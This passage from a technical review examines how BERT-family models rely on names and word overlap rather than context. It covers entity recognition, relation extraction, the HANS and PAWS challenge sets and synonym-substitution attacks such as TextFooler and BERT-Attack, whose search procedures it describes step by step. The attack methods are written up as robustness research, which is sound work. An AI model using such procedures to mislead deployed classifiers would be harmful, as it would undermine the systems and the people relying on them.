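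The average also obscures differences in error rates between groups. Precision barely changed, so almost all the loss came from names the system missed. If a hospital used this system to find and remove names from patient records before releasing them, these rates would leave about 3 of every 1,000 words in common American names readable, and 158 of every 1,000 words in Vietnamese names. Agarwal and colleagues tested news rather than medical records, so the rates could differ there, but a good overall score would not mean that every group of patients was equally protected.

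### How much the context can tell

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020), by the same four researchers, compares systems given only the word with systems given only its context. A normally fine-tuned BERT-large reached an F1 of 92.5 on CoNLL-2003, and a version fine-tuned and tested on single words reached 80.3. For the context-only score, the researchers replaced one word at a time with a placeholder in the normal system's input, and F1 fell to 51.6.

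The placeholder makes the context look less useful than it is. It did not appear in the fine-tuning data, and because the researchers also hid ordinary words, the system had to predict whether the missing word was a name at all. Its precision was only 43.1, so it often labelled ordinary words as names. In one respect the test was too easy, because the rest of a longer name stayed visible, as in "___ Jakobs". The results also depend on the dataset. About 65% of the name words in the CoNLL test set also occur in its training set, which helps a system that relies on words. On Wikipedia text, where the overlap was 42%, the word-only version scored 58.0 and the context-only version 52.2.

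People can't always work out an entity's type from the context either. Agarwal and colleagues showed annotators 200 sentences with a word missing, all of which an older context-only system had got wrong. The annotators' majority answer was right for 23.5% of the sentences and wrong for 55.5%. For example, they guessed that a person was missing from "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", where the missing word was "Italy". A system that followed the context in such cases would often make the same mistakes, so relying on the name is sometimes better.

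Ghaddar and colleagues built a fairer test of context from Wikipedia, using only sentences in which the context determines the entity's type. One is "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", where Obama is a Japanese city. They chose sentences that a widely used recognition system labelled confidently but wrongly, and that a simple context-only tagger labelled correctly. After people checked the sentences, 5,275 remained. A control set of similar size used the same names in their more familiar sense, such as Obama the president.

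A BERT-large model initialized with SpanBERT's weights scored 92.9 on the CoNLL test set, 98.5 on the control set and 75.6 on the misleading names. It found the boundaries of over 99% of these names, so nearly all its errors were wrong types. The sentences were natural and the researchers had not selected them for BERT's failures, so this result is stronger evidence than the attacks provide that BERT gives familiar names too much weight. It is also good evidence that BERT uses context, since a system that relied on the name alone would fail on nearly all of these sentences.

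How well a BERT-based system handles misleading names depends heavily on how developers build on the model. Ghaddar and colleagues also gave vectors from BERT's top four layers to a separate recurrent network, without fine-tuning BERT itself. This system scored 91.9 on the CoNLL test, almost the same as the 92.2 of a fine-tuned BERT-base, but only 38.3 on the misleading names, compared with 75.5. The CoNLL test did not reveal this difference, probably because the name and the context seldom conflict there. Both systems used the same kind of pretraining, but the fine-tuned one made far more use of the context. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, since BERT's score on the misleading names fell to about the level of the recurrent systems when the layers above the word vectors started from random weights.

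### Relation extraction with changed sentences

The bag-of-words experiment with ELMo suggested that a single word can often reveal a relation. A relation extraction system can also guess the relation from the names, since only a few relations are likely between a person and a city. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, fine-tuned BERT-base on TACRED, which has 42 labels including "no relation", and on Wiki80, which has 80 relations with 700 examples each. They then measured its F1 score on several changed versions of the test sentences.

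| Test sentences | Wiki80 | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 67.5 |
| New names of the same type | 78.4 | 57.8 |
| Similar words between the names | 81.6 | 60.4 |
| Frequent words replaced by rare ones | 80.2 | 64.7 |
| Synonyms and names chosen to cause errors | 52.9 | 37.7 |
| Letters changed to cause errors | 56.3 | 49.2 |
| Only the two names | 66.5 | 42.9 |
| Names hidden | 52.4 | 36.6 |

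Li and colleagues replaced names without searching for ones that would mislead the system, and the score fell by 8 to 10 points. They checked 200 of the sentences with new names or context words and found wrong labels in only two, so wrong labels don't explain the drop. As in entity recognition, attacks that chose changes for their effect on the system lowered the score far more.

BERT also did better when given only the two names than when given the rest of the sentence without them. Li and colleagues consider this contrary to human intuition, because people identify a relation mainly from the words around the names. But a placeholder hides the entity's type as well as its identity, and BERT had not learned from examples with hidden names, which makes the comparison less clear.

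Nolano and colleagues varied how much of this information a replacement preserves. They used the 6,277 TACRED test sentences in which the subject and object mentions both had Wikidata entries, and replaced one or both. In "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", Michelangelo could replace Leonardo as a name from the same role in the same relation. Barack Obama has the same type but comes from a different relation, and Stratolaunch, an aerospace company, has a different type. In the last version, a mask symbol replaces the name. The table averages F1 over six systems, one of them in two versions.

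| Replacement | Subject | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same role in the same relation | 53.8 | 50.1 | 48.1 |
| Same type, different relation | 50.5 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| Different type | 40.1 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
| Mask symbol | 33.5 | 20.6 | 14.5 |

The systems averaged 68.0 on what the paper calls the standard test set, and 35.0 over all the replacements. If the standard set means the full 15,509 sentences, some of the difference could come from the choice of sentences rather than the new names. The 35.0 also combines very different changes. Replacing a painter with another painter is a much more reasonable test than replacing him with a company, and the systems still averaged 53.8 when only the subject was replaced with another of the same kind. Ambiguous relations, like the one in "He lives in Italy", account for little of the loss, because they arose only in the different-type replacements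 and affected at most 7% of the new sentences for any relation.

The systems also differed widely in robustness. LUKE was the most robust, and its score fell only from 72.0 to 64.9 when both names came from the same roles, while SpanBERT's fell from 70.8 to 39.8. All six systems date from 2022 or earlier, so these results cannot be assumed to hold for the models of 2025 and 2026.

Nolano and colleagues conclude that the systems rely on names rather than entity types, because most predictions were not relations that the training data allowed between the two types. But the systems frequently answered "no relation", which Nolano and colleagues apparently counted as ignoring the types. A system that did use types might well give that answer to an unfamiliar pair, such as a company painting a wall. Their own scores also suggest that types matter, since F1 was 45.6 when the new object had the same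 type as the original and 22.9 when it had a different type.

### Training systems to use the context

One remedy for a system that relies too much on names is to hide some of them in training. Ghaddar and colleagues added copies of training sentences in which a mask symbol replaced a name, provided that at least three ordinary words came before or after it. This raised BERT-large's score on the misleading names from 75.6 to 82.9. Freezing the bottom half of the network, so that fine-tuning could not change its pretrained weights, worked about as well, with a score of 83.1.

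Adding noise to the names worked better still. For each pair of types, the researchers trained a vector that makes a name look like the wrong type, and added it to the name's input vector:

x′(New York) = x(New York) + e(place → person)

Here x is the normal input vector and e is the noise. In each round of training, they applied this noise to 80% of the eligible names, using a randomly chosen wrong type. A small extra layer learned to predict the wrong type, which trained the noise to be misleading. The main system still had to predict the right type, so it had to rely on the context. This raised the score on misleading names to 86.1, and all three methods together raised it to 89.7. The score on the ordinary test stayed at 92.8.

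Lin and colleagues had less success against their difficult names. With RoBERTa, their best method was to randomly replace the letters of names in the training data, which raised F1 from 63.4 to 66.3. The gain could be smaller because Ghaddar and colleagues kept only test sentences whose context determines the name's type, while many of Lin and colleagues' sentences may be like "James won the league", where better use of context cannot help.

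In relation extraction, adding training sentences with all the names hidden raised BERT's score on test sentences with hidden names from 52.4 to 74.7 on Wiki80, and from 36.6 to 55.9 on TACRED. Both new scores are well above what BERT achieved from the names alone. The sentences had contained enough evidence, but the original system had not learned to rely on it when the names were missing. Results on sentences with visible names improved only slightly. On the examples that BERT had got wrong when given only the names, F1 rose from 67.0 to 68.1 on Wiki80 and from 57.4 to 60.5 on TACRED.

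Training on varied names nearly removed the drop in F1 caused by new names. On Wiki80, F1 with new names rose from 78.4 to 85.5. On TACRED it rose from 57.8 to 64.6, but F1 on the original sentences fell from 67.5 to 64.3, so part of the gap closed because the system got worse on familiar names. Li and colleagues also trained BERT on examples from the attacks that search for errors. It then scored 72.1 on the TACRED sentences with harmful synonyms and names, higher than its 65.9 on the originals. As with RESEMBLE, the test apparently reused sentences that the system had gotten wrong before this training.

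Their last remedy, counterfactual augmentation, teaches the system when a relation is absent. In a sentence saying that Hanks lived in New York City, "lived in" is the evidence that he resided there. Li and colleagues looked for such words automatically with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a prediction. They applied it to BERT's attention weights:

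A(α) = α · ∫₀¹ ∂F(xα)/∂α dx

The formula increases an attention weight α from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the output F. Li and colleagues replaced the one or two most important words with a placeholder and changed the correct label to "no relation". With "no relation" included in the score this time, BERT's F1 on TACRED was 87.7 on the original sentences. It fell to 32.6 with one word replaced and 45.1 with two. After training on similar examples, the scores rose to 89.0 and 95.0.

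The low scores suggest that BERT often predicts a relation even when the evidence for it is gone, although the automatic method may sometimes have hidden the wrong word. The improvement is harder to interpret because the placeholder always came with the label "no relation" in the added training examples, so the system could do well just by learning that connection. The higher score with two placeholders would fit this. A test with ordinary words, such as "Hanks flew over New York City", would show whether the system had learned anything about the relation itself.

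## Challenge sets that swap who did what to whom

"The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, so a system that compares sentences by matching words has to treat them as equivalent. Several research groups have built challenge sets around such pairs. A challenge set is a fixed collection of items on which a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Every system is tested on the same items, whereas the attacks on entity recognition and relation extraction mostly searched for changes that a particular system handled badly. Because the experimenters know in advance which wrong answers the shortcut would produce, they can check whether a system makes those specific errors.

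### HANS: whether one sentence follows from another

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS for natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. A common training set, MNLI, has 392,702 pairs with the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". McCoy and colleagues suspected that systems trained on it learn three shortcuts:

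1. Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.
2. Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
3. Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

These shortcuts usually work in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so it gives the right answer 89% of the time. The other two shortcuts are right about 95% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A system could get those right by learning that such a negation signals a contradiction, and still use the shortcut for everything else.

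For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and a program generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a system could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. For example, in a sentence about a doctor and a lawyer, either could plausibly be visiting the other. In Ettinger's word-prediction test, by contrast, nouns such as "waitress" and "customer" suggested who was serving whom.

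If the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor", every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the lexical overlap shortcut leads to the answer "entailment". The other two shortcuts don't apply, because the hypothesis is not an unbroken run of the premise's words. The premise does not entail the hypothesis, since the lawyer may never have visited the doctor. People could disagree about whether this pair is neutral or a contradiction, so McCoy and colleagues accepted either label as "non-entailment".

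They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, where it reached an accuracy of 84%. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, it scored as follows:

| Shortcut | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

On pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, BERT's accuracy was 0%. Random guessing would have got about half of them right. BERT was also right on every pair such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the first sentence entails the second, and wrong on every pair such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where it doesn't. It gave the same answer regardless of who did what to whom, so its perfect score on the first kind doesn't show that it had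 worked out the roles.

The 16% for lexical overlap comes from the other three templates. BERT did best, at 39%, on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". But it also rejected 23% of the valid inferences from similar sentences with "and", so some of those correct answers may reflect a general tendency to predict "entailment" less often after such premises.

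People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors differed from BERT's. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 crowd workers who failed simple control questions. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so the shortcuts probably don't explain their mistakes.

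*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base scored 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the misleading overlap cases, though the second figure varied widely between training runs. The overall score can be deceptive, because a model that always answers "entailment" would get exactly 50%.

### PAWS: whether two sentences mean the same thing

Paraphrase detection has a similar problem. The Quora Question Pairs collection contains about 400,000 pairs of questions, but only about 1,000 of them use the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, therefore generated pairs in which the same words often mean different things. For "flights from New York to Florida", the procedure has four steps:

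1. A program labels each word with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. The sequence of labels becomes a template.
2. It refills the template with the original words, allowing each word only in a slot with its own label. "New York" and "Florida" can therefore change places.
3. A language model scores the results. The program takes the best sentence s′ that differs from the original s, and keeps it if LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3, where LM is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a sentence. This removes most of the unnatural sentences.
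4. Annotators correct or reject the new sentence, and five people judge whether the pair is a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

Swapping words usually changed the meaning, so the researchers obtained more paraphrases of the Wikipedia sentences by machine-translating them into German and back.

BERT-base, fine-tuned on ordinary Quora pairs, scored 90.5% on other ordinary pairs but 33.5% on the swapped ones. About 31% of the swapped Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a system that always answered "paraphrase" would do about as well. When Zhang and colleagues added 11,988 swapped pairs to the training data, BERT's score on the swapped test pairs rose to 85.0%, and its score on ordinary pairs stayed at 90.5%.

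A model could make part of that recovery without using word order, because always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% on the swapped pairs. DecAtt, an older system that ignores word order, rose from 33.3% to 67.4% with the same extra training, probably by learning to give that answer more often. The best evidence that BERT learned to use word order is therefore its lead over DecAtt, 85.0% to 67.4%. The lead was larger on the Wikipedia pairs, where the two answers are closer to equally common. After training on such pairs, BERT scored 90.4% and DecAtt 57.1%.

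BERT could therefore learn from fairly few examples to tell these sentences apart, without losing accuracy on ordinary questions. It is less clear how much it learned about roles in particular, because PAWS also includes pairs that swap adjectives, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and Zhang and colleagues give one score for all kinds of swap. BERT's training and test pairs also came from the same procedure. Training another system, DIIN, on swapped Quora pairs clearly improved its results on Wikipedia pairs, though much less than training on Wikipedia pairs did.

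### Shuffling the words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on a range of language tasks. They took test items that the models had answered correctly and made a cruder change, putting the words of one sentence in random order. In a second version, they swapped just two nouns. The table shows the percentage of answers that still matched the original labels, averaged over the three models. Yes and no answers were equally common, so guessing would give 50%.

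| Task | Words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Does one text entail another? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Are two news sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 94.3 |

Keeping the same answer is sometimes reasonable. A reader who sees "thrilling" among the scrambled words of a film review can guess that the review is positive, and Pham and colleagues estimated that a single word was enough to classify at least 60% of the reviews. Swapping two nouns in a review rarely makes a positive opinion negative.

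But some of the unchanged answers are wrong. A RoBERTa system correctly judged that a passage answered a question about how long Phillips had managed the Apollo missions. When the question became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", the system still judged that the passage answered it, with a confidence of 0.99. Pham and colleagues found 15 attention heads in this system that linked similar words in the question and the passage. Switching them off lowered accuracy on originally correct answers from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. The system was evidently matching words to answer these questions.

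Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both sentences of MNLI pairs in 100 ways, moving every word from its original position. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version, but random guessing would almost certainly do the same in 100 tries. The share of all shuffled versions that kept the correct label is more informative. Among pairs the model had answered correctly before shuffling, this share was 70.7% for RoBERTa-large and 77.5% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Sinha and colleagues did not publish a figure for BERT itself.

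They also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts, who labelled 58.1% and 37.8% correctly. They had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa got right, so the gap between RoBERTa and the experts looks larger than it would on a random sample. Still, RoBERTa gave confident answers to text that the experts found hard to interpret.

Some kinds of further training can reduce this insensitivity to word order. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences with two swapped words, and then fine-tuned it on each task. On the entailment task, the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling fell from 80.8% to 64.0%, while average accuracy on normal sentences rose slightly, from 72.2% to 73.2%. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, 2023) trained BERT-based systems to label shuffled sentences as invalid, which also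 made them more sensitive to word order.

### When BERT's vectors follow the order

Words such as "chopped", "chef" and "onion" usually reveal the roles alone, without help from word order. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) therefore looked separately at nouns in unexpected roles. They trained probes on BERT-base's vectors to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 examples of each from ordinary text. They counted a noun as typical if a probe could identify its role from its context-free vector, such as "chef" as a subject.

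For nouns in their usual role, the probes did well at every layer. For nouns in a different role, the early layers reflected the usual role, and only the later layers reflected the role in the sentence. An average over all nouns would have hidden this change, because most nouns in ordinary text are in their usual role.

Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped subjects and objects to get sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the same probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. Since the words were identical, the probes must have relied on information about their order. When the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, and trained new probes on them, accuracy on untypical nouns was close to chance, so a rough sense of which noun came earlier was not enough.

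McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same released version of BERT-base that Papadimitriou and colleagues probed, so its encoding and behaviour can be compared unusually directly. The pretrained vectors distinguish subject from object even in an absurd sentence, but the model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 0% when doctors and lawyers swapped roles as subject and object.

The probes, however, used each noun's vector, while a fine-tuned BERT classifies a sentence pair from the vector of the special token at the start. Denning and colleagues found little information about roles in that token's vector before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach BERT to add this information to the vector, but MNLI provided little training signal for doing so.

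### Whether the training set is to blame

McCoy and colleagues think BERT fails on HANS largely because of the training set. They cite earlier evidence that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, and consider it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset destroyed that ability. Their BERT system also got nearly everything right after they added examples like those in HANS to its training data. The recovery on PAWS supports the same conclusion.

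*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also provides some indirect support. In one experiment, models trained on graphs of each sentence's meaning, which show who did what to whom, predicted "entailment" on HANS even more often than models trained on text. This is possibly because the graphs of two sentences with the same participants also overlap heavily, so a model can learn to match symbols instead of words.

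But the training set can't be the whole explanation, because systems trained on MNLI differed in how strongly they adopted the shortcuts that work on it. SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, scored 11% on the misleading constituent cases, while two systems without it scored 1% and 3%. BERT scored 16% on the misleading overlap cases, perhaps because of its pretraining, while the other systems scored 1% to 2%. These differences are small, and all of the scores are poor.

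HANS therefore shows that a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI ignores who did what to whom in these sentences, whatever the cause, but not that BERT is unable to represent it. This behavior matters to anyone who plans to use such a system.

### Newer models and public test sets

Researchers still use HANS on newer models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to measure how much Llama 2, a text generator with 7 billion parameters, relied on the three shortcuts after fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small text generator, scored 52.3% on HANS with a few worked examples in its prompt. Strengthening some attention heads that help the model process grammar raised its score to 54.9%. An overall score near 50% could come from guessing or from answering "entailment" nearly every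 time, so it does not establish that Gemma uses the same shortcuts as BERT.

A model with about a billion parameters is also a poor guide to the largest models of 2026. Otmakhova and colleagues found that GPT-5 handled passive sentences much better than BERT did, which suggests progress, but putting a sentence into the passive doesn't change who did what to whom.

High scores on HANS or PAWS would need checking, because both sets have been public since 2019, with the correct answers included, and a model trained on web text may have seen them. That could inflate a high score, but it could not explain Gemma's low one. Putting new nouns and verbs into the HANS templates would detect a model that had memorised particular pairs, but detecting one that had learned the templates themselves would require new kinds of sentence.

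## Synonym attacks and the dispute over valid adversarial examples

Unlike HANS and PAWS, which each target a shortcut that researchers suspected in advance, synonym attacks can change any word in a text. A program replaces words with others of similar meaning until the system's answer changes. These attacks have produced some of the lowest scores ever published for BERT, and researchers have long argued about whether the altered texts still mean the same thing.

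### How TextFooler works

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented a program called TextFooler. It has no access to the inside of the system it attacks, and can only submit texts and read off the label and the confidence. Suppose the system has correctly labelled a film review as negative. TextFooler then goes through these steps:

1. It ranks the words by how much the confidence in "negative" falls when each is deleted, as in Dirkson and colleagues' attack on entity recognition, and leaves out very common words such as "the".
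2. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 substitutes from a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. It discards substitutes that are a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the text too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector.
4. If any remaining substitute changes the label, the program picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most, and moves on to the next word.

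Jin and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,000 test items from each of several datasets. The table shows their results for IMDB, a set of film reviews, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. For SNLI, they changed only the hypothesis. The table also includes results for a later attack, BERT-Attack.

| | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | SNLI, TextFooler | SNLI, BERT-Attack |
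|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 90.9% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy after | 13.6% | 11.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Words changed | 6.1% | 4.4% | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| Queries per text | 1,134 | 454 | 60 | 16 |

The reviews average 215 words, so TextFooler changed about 13 words in each. The SNLI hypotheses average eight words, and replacing one or two was usually enough to change BERT's prediction. In one pair, the prediction changed when "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore".

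Much of the drop in accuracy comes from how the attack chooses which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues chose those words at random, but still picked the most harmful substitutes, BERT's accuracy was 59.2% on SNLI and 80.8% on a collection of news items, compared with 4.0% and 12.5% under the full attack. The altered texts were also tailored to the model being attacked. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled an older recurrent network.

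BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a pretrained BERT to suggest the substitutes. It ranks the words in much the same way, then runs the whole sentence through the pretrained model and takes the model's most probable words at each position. It leaves the original word unmasked because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model might just as well suggest "dog". As the table shows, this attack needs fewer changes and far fewer queries than TextFooler. In one IMDB review, replacing "story" with "plot" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. But words that fit the same sentence can differ in meaning, and Li and colleagues concede that BERT sometimes suggests antonyms or unrelated words.

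### Whether the meaning survives

Both groups asked people to check their examples. In the TextFooler study, two judges labelled original and altered sentences, and the labels agreed for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. For BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. Some of BERT's supposed mistakes on MNLI may therefore have been reasonable, because the attack had changed the correct answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "A kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running", but if the attack replaces the second "kid" with "girl", the correct answer becomes "neutral".

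Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that such checks were too lenient. People may call two long texts similar because they differ by only a few words, so Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28. For half of the examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

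One of the reviews said that the makers of a film "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. It is hard to call the new label a mistake, because the altered review is no longer clearly praise.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of the attack, TFAdjusted. They raised the minimum similarity between the vectors for a word and its substitute to 0.9, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. (Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues put it at 0.5.) They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They set both similarity limits at the point where human raters, on average, agreed that the meaning was the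 same.

| Attacks on BERT | IMDB | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |

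Removing the limit on word similarity had the largest effect, bringing the success rate on IMDB back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the limit on sentence similarity and 15.0% without the grammar check. TFAdjusted's low success rates could understate how often a valid attack exists, because strict limits also exclude some good substitutes. Still, most of TextFooler's success depended on substitutes that people would not accept.

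Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reach a stronger conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four attacks on BERT-base: TextFooler; PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a dictionary; and BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT's own suggestions. They then took 100 single substitutions from each attack, showed each with a few words of context, and had ten people rate from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning. The share scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree") was only 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

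An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every change was acceptable. If r is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, they estimate

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · rⁱ

If each word substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack that changes three words has only a 1.4% chance. The paper concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning of the original text.

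The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of valid attacks too high, since people probably object more to a text with several changes. But the estimate could also be too low, because some texts have many words with good synonyms and others have hardly any. In the extreme case, where all the acceptable substitutions fell in the same texts and every text had the same number of changes, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The exact figure is uncertain, but most of the attacks would fail either way.

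They also found a flaw in how TextFooler measures similarity. After each replacement, the program compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large difference from the original. Correcting the comparison, without changing the similarity limits, reduced the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

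Preserving the meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the correct label. If a diner complains about a rude waiter, changing "waiter" to "chef" alters the facts but leaves the review negative. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 people to label texts from nine attacks as positive or negative. They gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. Most altered texts therefore kept their label, though few would pass Hauser and colleagues' test. When BERT mislabels a text that kept its label, it gets the sentiment wrong, but this doesn't show that it fails to recognise synonyms, because the substitutes often weren't synonyms.

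### AdvGLUE: adversarial examples that people have checked

One way to handle invalid adversarial examples is to remove them and test BERT on the rest. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE*, which introduced the AdvGLUE test set. They applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They ran the automatic attacks against a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTas, and kept only examples that fooled all three. For word-replacement attacks, they also rejected any text in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the set if at least four chose the original label.

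About 90% of the examples were rejected. The paper's summary attributes this to examples that changed the meaning or misled people, but its own breakdown doesn't support that. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80%, mostly because an example didn't fool all three systems or changed too many words. Of the examples that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% failed because people disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Roughly 30% to 50% of the examples the annotators saw therefore passed, a much better result for the attacks than the overall pass rate of about 10%.

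BERT-large averaged 85.8 on ordinary GLUE and 33.7 on AdvGLUE. The AdvGLUE average includes typing errors, irrelevant added sentences and examples written by people. The model scored 42.0 on the TextFooler examples alone and 45.2 on the BERT-Attack examples. DeBERTa, a later encoder that played no part in choosing the examples, still fell from 92.7 to 60.9 overall.

AdvGLUE is a good reply to the claim that synonym attacks work only by producing nonsense, because it contains hundreds of altered texts that people label correctly and several models get wrong. But the scores don't measure how often such texts occur, because Wang and colleagues selected texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. This selection partly explains why BERT can score below chance. Only 9.0% of TextFooler's attempts on film reviews, and 1.6% on MNLI, fooled the model and passed all the filters. These figures are consistent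 with the low success rates for TFAdjusted, although AdvGLUE also requires an example to fool several models.

People can construct such examples too. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked crowd workers to fool a classifier by replacing words while keeping the text natural and its sentiment unchanged, and 49% of the attempts succeeded. But even people who try to preserve the sentiment often fail. Other readers judged that only 58% of the human-made adversarial examples had kept it.

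### What a changed label says about meaning

An attack that passes every check, as changing "story" to "plot" surely would, shows that BERT's decision was sensitive to that word, but not why. BERT's vectors may not encode how close the two words are in meaning. They may encode it well, but fine-tuning has led the system to associate one of the words with favourable reviews. Or the review may have been a borderline case, where almost any change would have reversed the decision.

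The beach example is even harder to interpret. The premise describes a child holding a beach ball, so replacing "child" and "beach" in the hypothesis also removed the main words the two sentences shared. BERT may have missed that a shore is a beach, but it may also have reacted to the loss of matching words, or to "youngster" being less common than "child".

Hauser and colleagues found some evidence for this second kind of explanation. In the news collection, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the fine-tuning data, and the substitutes 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. The substitutes were also more typical of other labels. In the news data, 67% of the original words were relatively most frequent in texts with the correct label, compared with 25% of the substitutes. A system that had simply learned which words go with which label would be vulnerable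 to these changes, whatever pretraining had taught it about the words' meanings.

Errors that appear after replacing one person's name with another, or swapping subject and object, also have several possible causes. But the experimenter chooses beforehand which property the change affects, and can compare the errors with the results of a probe for that property. A synonym search can alter a verb in one text and an adjective in the next, so its success rate can't be compared with a probing score for entity types or semantic roles.

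### Adversarial training

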